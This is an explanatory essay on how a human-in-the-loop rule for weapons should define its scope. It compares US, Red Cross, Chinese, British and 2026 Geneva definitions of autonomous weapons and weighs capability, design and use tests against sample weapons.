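# Which weapons a human-in-the-loop rule should cover: defining offensive systems that select targets or initiate lethal force

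## The rule and the steps of an attack it refers to

A human-in-the-loop rule for weapons requires a person to take a positive decision before a weapon attacks. JD Vance, the US vice president, told graduating cadets at the Air Force Academy in May 2026 that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines", as Small Wars Journal (2026) reported. Legislators, campaigners and companies that sell AI to armed forces have written versions of the rule. But machines have done part of the work of an attack for decades. Since 1980 the US Navy has had a gun that can find and fire at incoming missiles by itself, and a homing missile steers itself once a pilot has launched it. The rule therefore has to specify which weapons it covers, because a rule that covered every such machine would disrupt much ordinary military practice, and a narrowly worded one might miss the weapons that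 prompted it.

Under one common wording of the rule, a human must be in the loop for "offensive systems that select targets or initiate lethal force". The quoted phrase is the scope clause, which determines which systems the rule applies to. The requirement to have a human in the loop is the duty the rule imposes for those systems.

A rule's scope and the duty it imposes vary independently. A 2022 British Ministry of Defence policy paper, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022), called for "context appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". Its scope is fairly definite, but its duty is very loose. When a member of the House of Lords asked how the ministry would spell out the duty for officers, the minister answered that officials were still exploring the matter. The United States has a strict duty with a very narrow scope, defined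 by a kind of decision rather than a particular piece of hardware. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promises a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. According to Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024), US defence policy makes such a promise nowhere else.

The phrase "offensive systems that select targets or initiate lethal force" names two functions that a system can perform with or without a person's approval, so a weapon can be covered by the rule and still comply with it. If the rule instead covered only weapons that attack "without human intervention", as official definitions of autonomous weapons commonly do, a weapon with a human in the loop would fall outside it, and requiring a human in the loop would amount to banning every weapon the rule covered. The wording about offensive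 systems also lets an official decide whether the rule covers a system before asking whether anyone approved its actions, but it depends heavily on the verbs "select" and "initiate", which make sense only in relation to the sequence of an attack.

### The steps of an attack

Military doctrine divides an attack into many steps. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes NATO's procedure. When staff know of a target in advance, they put it on a list of candidates, check the intelligence behind it, assess whether the law permits an attack on it, and rank it against other targets. The unit that attacks must still confirm that it has found the listed target. When a target turns up during operations, there is no time for this, and forces use a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. Six steps are enough for a scope clause: detect, identify,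 select, decide, release and strike.

Detection means that a sensor registers something, such as a radar echo, a patch of heat or a movement. Machines have long done this, and a person usually only points the sensor or watches a screen. The SGR-1, a sentry gun that South Korea installed for testing along its border with North Korea in 2010, senses people by heat and motion and alerts a command centre.

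Identification means determining what kind of object the sensor has found. An operator can do this by looking at a camera image, or software can compare the sensor's reading with a target profile, a stored pattern such as the shape, radar signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme, uses software to classify objects in drone video and satellite images and passes the labels to human analysts.

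Selection is the choice of the particular person or object to attack. A pilot may pick one aircraft out of several on a radar screen, or a munition may fly at the first thing that fits its profile. A human and a machine can also share this step. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports, from interviews with experts and Ukrainian officials, that its operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station and that, once it was near, its onboard computer chose the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall instead. Because people chose the place and software chose the object, a definition of "select" needs to make clear whether it covers such a case.

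The next step is deciding whether and when to attack the selected target. Many accounts combine this step with selection. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the intergovernmental talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, separates them. The distinction is useful because a person can control one step without the other. Israel's Iron Dome detects an incoming rocket and sends a recommended response to an operator, who has only moments to give or withhold the command to fire. The computer in effect proposes the target, and a person decides whether to attack it. Legal questions also arise at this step, such as whether the target is military and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian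 Law* that humans must answer these questions and cannot delegate them to a machine process.

Release is the act that initiates force, such as a trigger pull, a launch or a command to detonate. The strike is everything after that until impact. During a strike, a person may steer a drone by radio or fibre-optic cable, may only watch with the power to abort, or may have no further part. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, imagines a missile with AI targeting in airspace without communications. A commander authorises force and an operator launches the missile, after which nobody can overrule it. In Ukraine, people often lose control later in the strike. Michael Carey writes in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that jamming cuts the radio link to attack drones so regularly that the human contribution often ends at lock-on, hundreds of metres short of the target.

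These steps do not always come in the same order. A pilot who fires a homing missile at an aircraft goes through them more or less as listed. With a loitering munition, which flies over an area until it finds something to attack, the launch comes first, and detection, identification and selection happen in the air. A person can therefore also act before the first step. The ICRC calls this activation. A person switches the weapon on, and its sensor readings then trigger the force. Carey notes that on US warships with the Aegis air-defence system, the commander chooses beforehand among programs that give the machine more or less autonomy against different threats, rather than approving every interception. Whether such a choice counts as selecting a target is disputed, as is whether force begins when a loitering munition is launched or when it makes its final dive.

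### In, on and out of the loop

The loop vocabulary is a way of saying where in this sequence the person stands, or at least it tries to be. It is older than the debate about weapons. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces it to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. In November 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic gave an early public statement of the vocabulary as it applies to weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) presents it as a division that people often make, into three classes of robotic weapon:

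- human in the loop: robots that select targets and deliver force "only with a human command";
- human on the loop: robots that do so while a human operator oversees them and "can override the robots' actions";
- human out of the loop: robots that do so "without any human input or interaction".

Even the early examples were hard to place in these classes. The SGR-1 could not fire without a human command, which puts a person in the loop, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. Germany's Mantis, a gun system for protecting bases, could fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target while the operator only had to monitor it. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether monitoring included the power to stop it. The group also used a fourth term, "fully autonomous weapons", for weapons with a human out of the loop and for those with a human on the loop whose supervision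 is so limited that it hardly matters. This term takes the quality of supervision into account, while the three classes consider only the human's position relative to the loop.

The US government sorts weapons differently, under Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, pairs "in the loop" with the directive's semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" with its human-supervised autonomous weapons, and "out of the loop" with its autonomous weapons. The pairing is approximate. The directive's "autonomous" class also includes the supervised kind, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) points out. Its semi-autonomous class includes "fire and forget" missiles, which strike targets that a person has identified.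 With these missiles, the person is in the loop until the launch and out of it during the strike.

These are policy terms, not agreed legal categories, and no treaty rule depends on them. The directive does not contain the words "human in the loop", an omission that Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote it in 2023, calls intentional. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can satisfy by authorising a mission beforehand. Even so, the writer in Providence had lost count of how many times defence officials assured an audience that US policy would always keep a human in the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticises the interchangeable use of the loop terms, the Pentagon's terms and phrases such as "meaningful human control", since some concern what a weapon can do and others what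 a military permits.

A more serious objection is that whether a weapon has a human in the loop depends on which steps the loop includes. Providence gives the example of the AMRAAM, a US air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile, which then flies to a set volume of space, picks up the aircraft on its own radar and works out how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop if it includes choosing the target and releasing the missile, but out of it if it covers only the missile's steering. DiNapoli makes the same point with adaptive cruise control, where the driver is in the loop of driving the car but only on the loop of keeping the distance. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop; others would count the same human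 as on it. Horowitz adds that some commander has always authorised the use of force at the level of whole operations, so in that sense every weapon has a human in the loop and the phrase does not exclude any weapon.

DiNapoli and Horowitz conclude that the defence department should drop the phrase "human in the loop". DiNapoli would replace it with "meaningful human control" and Horowitz with "human judgment". Their case seems right against the phrase alone, but it is much weaker against a rule that specifies which step needs a person's decision. Whether a weapon meets the rule "No release until a person has approved this target" does not depend on where one draws the boundary of its control system. Read strictly, then, a human is in the loop when the weapon cannot attack until a person takes a positive decision, and on the loop when the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and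 can stop it. How much that person must know, and how much time they must have, for the approval to be meaningful is a further question about the duty the rule imposes.

### Wording that catches too much or too little

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) uses the legal term "over-inclusive" for a scope definition that covers cases that do not need regulating, given the regulation's purpose, and "under-inclusive" for one that leaves out cases it should cover.

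A law meant to ensure that a person decides on every killing would have the wrong scope if it covered "any weapon that uses artificial intelligence". It would cover a rifle whose sight uses a neural network to steady the picture, although a soldier picks the target and pulls the trigger. It would not cover a machine gun wired to a simple motion sensor, which fires at whatever moves and contains no AI. The ICRC observes that autonomous weapons can be technically rudimentary and need not rely on AI. Broadening or narrowing the definition would not correct both errors, because the use of AI is the wrong feature to base it on.

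Whether a scope clause is too broad or too narrow depends on the rule's purpose, and advocates of a human in the loop do not all have the same one. Vance is concerned with who decides over life and death. The ICRC worries, among other things, that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know in advance what it will strike, or exactly when and where. A weapon that attacks only uncrewed aircraft hardly raises Vance's concern but may well raise the ICRC's. Anyone who calls a scope clause too broad should therefore say what the rule is supposed to achieve.

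*Defining the scope of AI regulations* also uses precision and practicability as tests of a definition, meaning that one can tell clearly, and with little effort, whether a given case falls under it. A clause could cover exactly the right weapons and still fail these tests. For example, an inspector cannot tell by looking at a sentry gun with an automatic mode whether anyone ever switches that mode on.

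### Seven test weapons

Seven real weapons and tools involve a person at different steps of an attack, and any proposed wording of the rule can be tested against them.

1. A ship's close-in gun against missiles, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, which an operator can switch to automatic fire.
2. A loitering munition that seeks radars, such as Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s.
3. A missile that a pilot locks onto an aircraft before launch, such as the AMRAAM.
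4. A drone that keeps its lock on a target after losing its radio link, such as early versions of the American Switchblade 600.
5. A drone that people send to an area and that picks its own object there, as at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.
6. Software that recommends targets to an officer who approves them, such as Israel's Habsora, which cross-checks phone, image and location data.
7. An anti-vehicle mine, which soldiers lay and which a passing vehicle sets off.

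## The definitions used by governments and the Red Cross

Governments have been writing definitions of autonomous weapons since 2012, and many of the definitions use nearly the same verbs but cover very different sets of weapons. By the American definition, the Phalanx gun in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon, so the US Navy has had autonomous weapons at sea for more than four decades. By the definitions that China and the United Kingdom once put forward, none of the seven test weapons is autonomous, and perhaps no weapon in any arsenal is. Much of the difference seems to come from how each government meant to use its definition. A broad definition imposes little burden if the weapons it covers only need an extra review, but it greatly restricts a government that has promised never to build or use them.

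### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then the US deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012. The department uses its definitions to decide which weapons need special approval, but the directive does not ban any kind of weapon. The definitions are also used well beyond these approvals. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, a survey of national definitions from the US Air Force's Air University, traces the most common definition of lethal autonomous weapons to the directive.

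*Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a US government working paper for the Geneva talks, explains that officials wrote the US definitions with existing weapons in mind and deliberately left out how sophisticated the machine's reasoning is. They focused on whether people can rely on the weapon to select and engage targets, so a crude weapon can count as autonomous while a sophisticated one does not.

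The 2012 text defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets ...". The definition includes human-supervised weapons, whose operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by a human operator". Its software may find, track and rank targets, time the shot and steer the munition, as long as the operator decides which target to engage.

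Most of the test weapons are easy to place in these categories. The AMRAAM is semi-autonomous because the pilot has picked the aircraft, and so is a Switchblade that keeps its lock after the radio link fails. The Harpy is autonomous because the people who launch it choose an area and the munition finds the radar. The Phalanx in automatic mode is autonomous and supervised. The drone at the petrol station is harder to place because people and software shared the choice of target, and lawyers and officials disagree about how broadly to interpret "specific target groups".

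According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive's exclusions also include cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire, and mines. The exclusion of mines covers anti-vehicle mines, even though they strike without anyone choosing the vehicle. Targeting software such as Habsora is outside the directive because it is not a weapon system.

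The department revised the directive in January 2023 and kept the three categories. It replaced "human operator" with "operator", but the directive defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, so, as Sari notes, the decision reserved to the operator remains a human one. (The Congressional Research Service's primer of March 2026 still quotes the older phrase.) The larger changes concern duties. Paul Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 text, says the requirement that relevant personnel be able to audit and explain the technologies and data sources in these weapons is new. A weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise stop or seek more input from the operator. Scharre takes this to mean that the department cannot field autonomous weapons without limits of time and geography.

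The Pentagon can require a second, senior review for weapons it classes as autonomous. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a covered weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three officials must approve it again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive also exempts several kinds of autonomous weapons, some of them defensive.

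This procedure does not require a human in the loop. The directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies to semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons alike. In a 2018 paper, US officials called "appropriate" a flexible term and wrote that the right level can differ between weapons, domains of warfare and functions of a single weapon. The Congressional Research Service adds that human judgment means people take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not mean manual control. A commander who sends a Harpy over an area that holds only enemy air-defence radars could meet that standard without approving a particular radar as the target.

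In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the defense secretary, until 3 September to update the directive, and required yearly reviews after that to keep up with AI. The White House wanted the military to adopt AI systems deliberately and in a way that respects the chain of command. In the last week of the 90-day period, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* urged the Pentagon to build human control into the hardware and software instead of relying on another definition.

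By early December there was no public sign of a new directive, so the January 2023 text is the latest public version. It is not known what the update changes, if the department has written it. The Pentagon may have issued it quietly. In April 2026 it approved a revised doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it, and Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* revealed the change in June. Congress, at least, should hear of a new directive, because a 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change.

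The American targeting doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, "in which a human initiates actions", and foresees a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". When Bloomberg asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. The reply does not specify which decisions are critical, and its claim about targets concerns only AI technologies, so it does not necessarily cover a Phalanx, which uses conventional software to pick out and shoot at missiles.

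### The Red Cross definition

For a meeting of experts it held in 2014, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defined autonomous weapon systems as "weapons that can independently select and attack targets". It explained that such weapons have autonomy in the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. In May of that year it presented a summary of the meeting to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict or ban weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

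Since 2021 the ICRC has used a shorter definition, in which autonomous weapon systems "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". It sensibly omits acquiring and tracking targets, since many weapons under close human control do both. Under this definition, a weapon is autonomous if the person who activates it does not choose the specific target.

This definition does not contain the words "lethal", "offensive" or "artificial intelligence". It covers the Phalanx in automatic mode, the Harpy and the drone at the petrol station. It also covers anti-vehicle mines, which explode when a vehicle sets off their sensor, and the user cannot know in advance which vehicle that will be. The ICRC and the Pentagon disagree about whether this common weapon counts as autonomous.

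The ICRC does not propose banning every weapon covered by this wide definition, which would be unworkable because navies would lose their last defence against missiles. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand and predict, to prohibit those that target people, and to limit the use of the rest. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law and policy blog, renewed the call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the international campaign Stop Killer Robots has a similar scheme, which would prohibit weapons that target people or escape meaningful human control and restrict the others. A human-in-the-loop rule that borrowed the Red Cross definition would cover the same wide range of weapons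 without these distinctions, so exceptions would have to be added.

The definition has no legal force. The ICRC can propose law to states but cannot make it.

### The narrow definitions of China and the United Kingdom

In April 2018 China gave the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the body in which CCW parties discuss autonomous weapons, a position paper that listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon system:

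- lethality, meaning a payload sufficient to kill;
- autonomy, in the sense that no human intervenes or exercises control at any point while the weapon carries out its task;
- "impossibility for termination", so that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started;
- "indiscriminate effect", so that it kills and maims whatever the conditions, scenarios and targets;
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

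A weapon must have all five characteristics to qualify. The Harpy does not, because it attacks only radars and does not learn. Even a mine, which nobody can call off remotely and which discriminates poorly, does not qualify, because it never learns. The "indiscriminate effect" condition also makes the class nearly redundant, because the law of war already prohibits weapons that cannot be directed at a military target. In the same month, the Chinese delegation said it favoured a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons. Under this definition, such a ban would have restricted China, or anyone else, very little.

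In a second paper in 2022, China used the five characteristics to define only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and it put those that people can suspend at any time and use within the law in an "acceptable" category. In effect, China had admitted that its original definition covered only a small and alarming subset of autonomous weapons.

The British definition was demanding in a different way. In its doctrine on unmanned aircraft, most recently in 2017, the Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system would understand what its commander wanted to achieve and choose among possible courses of action without depending on human oversight. A system without this ability counted as automated, even if it selected its own targets. The ministry could therefore say truthfully that Britain had no autonomous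 weapons and no intention of developing them. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition was clearly out of step with those of most other governments and hampered Britain in international debate.

The objection is fair, and it applies to China's list as well. Both definitions classify a weapon by abilities, such as understanding or open-ended learning, that have little to do with whether a person decided on the attack. A drone that fires at the first warm shape it detects, without any understanding, raises the human-in-the-loop question as much as any other weapon. The definitions are also hard to apply, because an inspector would need a way to test whether a machine understands intent.

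By 2022 the ministry was writing about weapons that "identify, select and attack targets", which is much closer to the common wording, but it did not make that phrase an official definition. In December 2023 another Lords committee recommended that the government adopt one, and the government declined.

### Paragraph 25 of the Geneva report

In September 2026 the United States, Russia, China and the United Kingdom all accepted the same description of lethal autonomous weapons, drafted by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The GGE called it a characterization, which let states agree on it without committing themselves to a legal definition. The CCW's 128 parties take decisions by consensus, so a single objection can stop a text. In 2023 they asked the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging whether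 the instrument would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the work over 30 days of formal meetings. From 2024 the group worked on a draft that he kept revising, known as the rolling text.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists several documents from the last year of drafting. The chair circulated a version on 18 December 2025. He explained his changes to observers in January, as Acheson (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, and circulated another version on 5 June after a week of talks in March. A draft of the final report followed on 7 July, with the characterization in paragraph 25. In August, the ICRC (2026) called the characterization "workable and principled" and warned against narrowing its scope. On 31 August, the first day of the final session, the chair was still proposing new wording for that paragraph. Delegations adopted the report by consensus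 in the session of 4 September, which ran past midnight.

All the earlier versions, including the one of December 2025, were drafts. In the chair's version that Sari quotes, the system joined one or more weapons to "functionally integrated" technology and could identify, select and engage a target while no operator intervened. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commentary also by Sari, gives the adopted paragraph 25. It has four elements:

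- The system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". A gun, its radar and its computer can therefore count as one system.
- It is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The three verbs stand with "and" between them, so a system that selects targets but leaves the firing to a person is outside. What "capable of" takes in is disputed.
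- It does so "in a way that results in loss of life". The chair's version that Sari quotes lacks these words, and they raise the question of whether a weapon that destroys only equipment belongs to the class.
- It does so "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The Pentagon's qualifiers "once activated" and "further" are missing, although somebody switches on every weapon at some point.

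Sari's main worry in the commentary is the phrase "operating together". Under the older wording, a component belonged to the system only if the weapon needed it to function. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery was therefore not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the data. The chair told delegates that the new phrase means the same thing and avoids terms that delegations might understand differently. Sari is not convinced, because in a modern network one sensor may spot a candidate target, a program somewhere else may check it, and whichever launcher is best placed may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. All the parts operate together, yet no designer has integrated them into one weapon, and nobody could list them in advance. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review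 the legality of new weapons, and under the new phrase they might also have to review equipment that is not a weapon.

This is a weakness for anyone who has to apply the paragraph to particular equipment. It matters less for a rule about decisions, because the last element still concerns whether a person operating the whole arrangement intervened. Habsora is an example. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, observed that the earlier rolling text would not cover decision-support software of this kind. The same seems true of the adopted wording as long as an officer approves each target. If an army connected the software to drones that attacked its recommended targets without anyone intervening, the software would become one of the components operating together, and the combination would fall within the paragraph.

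The American delegate welcomed the characterization as flexible and clear at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate said earlier attempts had failed partly because states needed to avoid wording that covered too much or too little. Italy called the characterization broad enough for negotiators to refine later. In Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a campaigner at Stop Killer Robots said states had substantially diluted the text in the final hours. One rights group thought the definition itself was weaker.

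Most of the cuts that campaigners have detailed concern the duties. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for removing references to design and development, ethical considerations, and the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of the weapons. The report from the talks still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. According to Italy, people may exercise these directly or indirectly. Indirect control could presumably include a commander's decision before the launch, so this requirement falls well short of a human in the loop.

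### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE recommended that the treaty's Review Conference endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The dispute in November was about whether to start negotiating a treaty.

By September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. By the time of the conference, around 100 states supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Their reasons were partly humanitarian. The ICRC argues that users find it hard to predict and limit the effects of these weapons, which makes it hard to obey the rules that protect civilians. The UN human rights office warned about accountability, and about armed groups and criminals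 getting hold of weapons that target people. At the preparatory meeting, Austria's delegate made a more legal argument, saying that without common rules there would be "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine existing law. Austria also doubted that more discussion would settle what the experts had failed to settle in their last week. Panama more bluntly questioned the value of a group that would repeat the discussions of the past ten years.

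Russia answered that international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, already applies in full to these weapons, and that it saw no convincing argument for further prohibitions or restrictions. It also argued that the weapons have large humanitarian advantages and that each state should decide for itself what forms human control takes. The United States also prefers national guidelines to a treaty, Reuters reported. In a 2018 white paper, it argued that automated selection and engagement can strike military targets more accurately and with less harm to civilians. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate wanted more time to work out how existing rules apply, when a modified system needs a new legal review, and what states can learn from each other's practice while the technology changes quickly. India also wanted the discussions to continue. It cautioned against stigmatising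 the technology and pointed out that states face different security situations.

Both sides accept that existing law applies, but they disagree about whether general rules, which each state interprets for itself, are enough when a machine chooses the target. The American argument about accuracy is a good reason not to ban all autonomous weapons. It is a weaker reason to reject a treaty that would ban some and regulate the others, which is what most supporters were asking for. The argument that the technology changes quickly is stronger, since treaties are slow to amend and a definition from 2026 may become outdated. But the chair said the experts had tried to write a characterization that would last for years.

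Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, which was enough to block it under the consensus rule. Early on Saturday 21 November, the parties agreed as a compromise to continue work for two more years towards a possible set of rules and other measures by 2028. They have not decided whether the result will be binding. Brazil's ambassador complained that the technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but accepted that others might see it as a disappointment.

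Paragraph 25 remains a consensus description without legal force, and states are free to reopen it and may well want to. Military powers probably found it easier to accept a fairly wide description while no prohibition depended on it. A government that expects a ban to follow has the same reason China and Britain once had to ask for narrower wording.

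## What a system can do, what it was built for, and how it is used

The ICRC's definition and paragraph 25 of the Geneva report both describe weapons that act without human intervention. If a human-in-the-loop rule used this wording to define its scope, a weapon would fall outside the rule as soon as it complied. For example, if an army fitted its Harpies with a radio link so that an operator approved each radar target before the munition dived, the rule would no longer cover them. In effect, the rule would ban operating weapons without human intervention.

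A drafter may want only to ban weapons that attack without an operator approving each target. The definition becomes a problem when the rule has further clauses, for example that the operator must have at least thirty seconds to decide and that the army must keep a record of each approval. Those clauses don't apply to a weapon whose operator approves each target, because it is outside the class. An army could give its operators two seconds and keep no records without breaking either clause. For these duties to keep applying, the drafter has to define the class by something that stays the same after a person joins the loop.

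A definition can rely on a system's function, as the common wording about offensive systems does. It can instead rely on capability, in which case it covers any system that could attack without a person, even if a person now approves every attack. The two definitions give different results for a weapon whose firing circuit stays open until somebody presses a button. If its software picks the targets, a definition by function covers it, but a definition by capability does not, because the weapon cannot attack alone. An army can therefore take a weapon out of a class defined by capability by removing its ability to attack alone. This is a more respectable way to avoid the rule than adding a radio link and ordering its use, although the clauses about time and records stop applying here too.

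### One gun, three tests

Verbs such as "select" and "attack" leave open whether a system must be able to do these things, must have been built to do them, or must be doing them now. Existing texts use all three tests. The American directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, uses a capability test because it covers systems that "can" select and engage targets. The same directive describes semi-autonomous weapons by what they are meant to engage, which is closer to a design test. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon reportedly promises that its AI "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" where law or policy requires human control (Varella 2026, *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*). That promise restricts use but would not stop anyone from building a system with the ability.

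The South Korean SGR-1 sentry gun shows how far what a system can do, what it was built for, and how it is used can differ. In one hypothetical case, the gun had the automatic mode that an engineering journal reported, and in another it had no such mode until a later software update added one.

| State of the gun | Capability test | Design test | Use test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic mode exists, soldiers leave it off | Covered | Depends on what the maker built the gun for | Not covered |
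| Automatic mode exists, soldiers switch it on | Covered | Depends on what the maker built the gun for | Covered |
| No automatic mode | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Update adds the mode, soldiers leave it off | Covered | Not covered, if the original purpose decides | Not covered |
| Update adds the mode, soldiers switch it on | Covered | Not covered, if the original purpose decides | Covered |

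The design test does worst on the last row. The gun is shooting at people whom nobody has picked out, yet it falls outside the class because its makers designed it for something else. The use test covers the gun in that row, but it also brings back the trap, since the gun is in the class only while it attacks without a person. The capability test covers the gun whenever the mode exists, including on nights when a soldier approves every shot.

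### The choice made in Geneva

The GGE settled on capability, at least in its main sentence, after a dispute over whether to write "can", "designed to" or "to". The September 2025 draft referred to a combination that "can select and engage a target", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. By the final week some delegations wanted "designed to" instead of "can", a change that Spain's delegate attributed to India. On the afternoon of 31 August, according to an automatic UN (2026) transcript, the chair proposed a compromise in which components "operate together to identify, select and engage" a target. Ireland objected that "to" could suggest the intention behind a system rather than its potential effects. Britain, Russia and Pakistan also asked for "can" back. The next morning, according to a UN (2026) transcript, Israel preferred to keep "to", which in its view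 tied the components more clearly to the functions that characterise the system.

China went furthest, proposing to cover a system only if it "is designed primarily to cause death to persons". Its delegate argued that the draft would otherwise cover equipment built to mark targets or illuminate a battlefield, because such equipment could kill someone in extreme circumstances. The chair replied that armies have often used weapons for something other than their original purpose, and that intentions are not always clear. He gave the example of the German 88-millimetre gun, which was built for use against aircraft and then found to be extremely effective against tanks.

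On 4 September, hours before the group adopted the report, he put the outcome on record in a formal session. According to the UN transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement. He also said that the characterization does not depend on a system's design purpose or primary function, and that "the Group considered and did not adopt proposals framed in those terms". No delegation disputed this when he opened the floor. Turkey spoke only to record its general reservations, including its view that the paragraph is descriptive and open to later revision.

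The statement is good evidence of what the words mean, although it is the chair's account of an understanding and is not part of paragraph 25. It also fits awkwardly with a sentence in the paragraph's first subparagraph. In the draft that delegations discussed on 31 August, that sentence excluded a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack determine its specific target or group of targets. The chair was still explaining the exclusion on 4 September. The exclusion depends on what people did in a particular attack, whereas the rest of the definition depends on what the system can do. Germany's remarks suggest that delegations had fire-and-forget missiles in mind, but nothing in the sentence limits it to them. Read literally, it seems to exclude the SGR-1 whenever a soldier has picked out the person to shoot at, whatever else the gun could do. On that reading, a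 human-in-the-loop rule that copied all of paragraph 25 would exempt any weapon whose operators choose each target themselves.

### Arguments for and against each test

The best argument for a design test is that many machines have abilities nobody intends to use. A commercial drone that can follow a person and carry a small load could be adapted to attack that person. A law covering everything "capable" of such an attack would include a large part of the civilian drone market. A design test would exclude these products, and officials can often establish a weapon's intended purpose from contracts, manuals and test records before any soldier receives it. The test would also exclude a missile with an autonomous function left over from an earlier programme that its crews are never trained to use.

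The maker writes most of the documents that record a weapon's intended purpose. If the scope of a rule depends on that purpose, a company can describe its product as a remotely controlled weapon with an emergency mode, and officials have to argue about motives. Ireland called "designed to" a loophole, and Mexico said such wording would exclude a whole range of autonomous weapons. The test is weaker still for improvised weapons, because a drone that a unit assembles from a commercial airframe, a small computer and downloaded software may have no single designer whose purpose could be tested. The American directive partly avoids the problem because the Pentagon is classifying its own weapons and has little reason to deceive itself. That safeguard is missing when one state applies a rule to another, or a regulator applies one to a supplier.

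A capability test is harder to evade, since nobody can credibly deny an ability that a weapon has demonstrated on a test range. It also works during development, when changes are cheap. The usual objection is that the class becomes too large. France and Ireland answered this at the March session in Geneva, according to a UN (2026) transcript. France said that the characterization does not prejudge any prohibition or restriction. Ireland wanted to "cast a wide net at the start", because a weapon in the class need not be prohibited.

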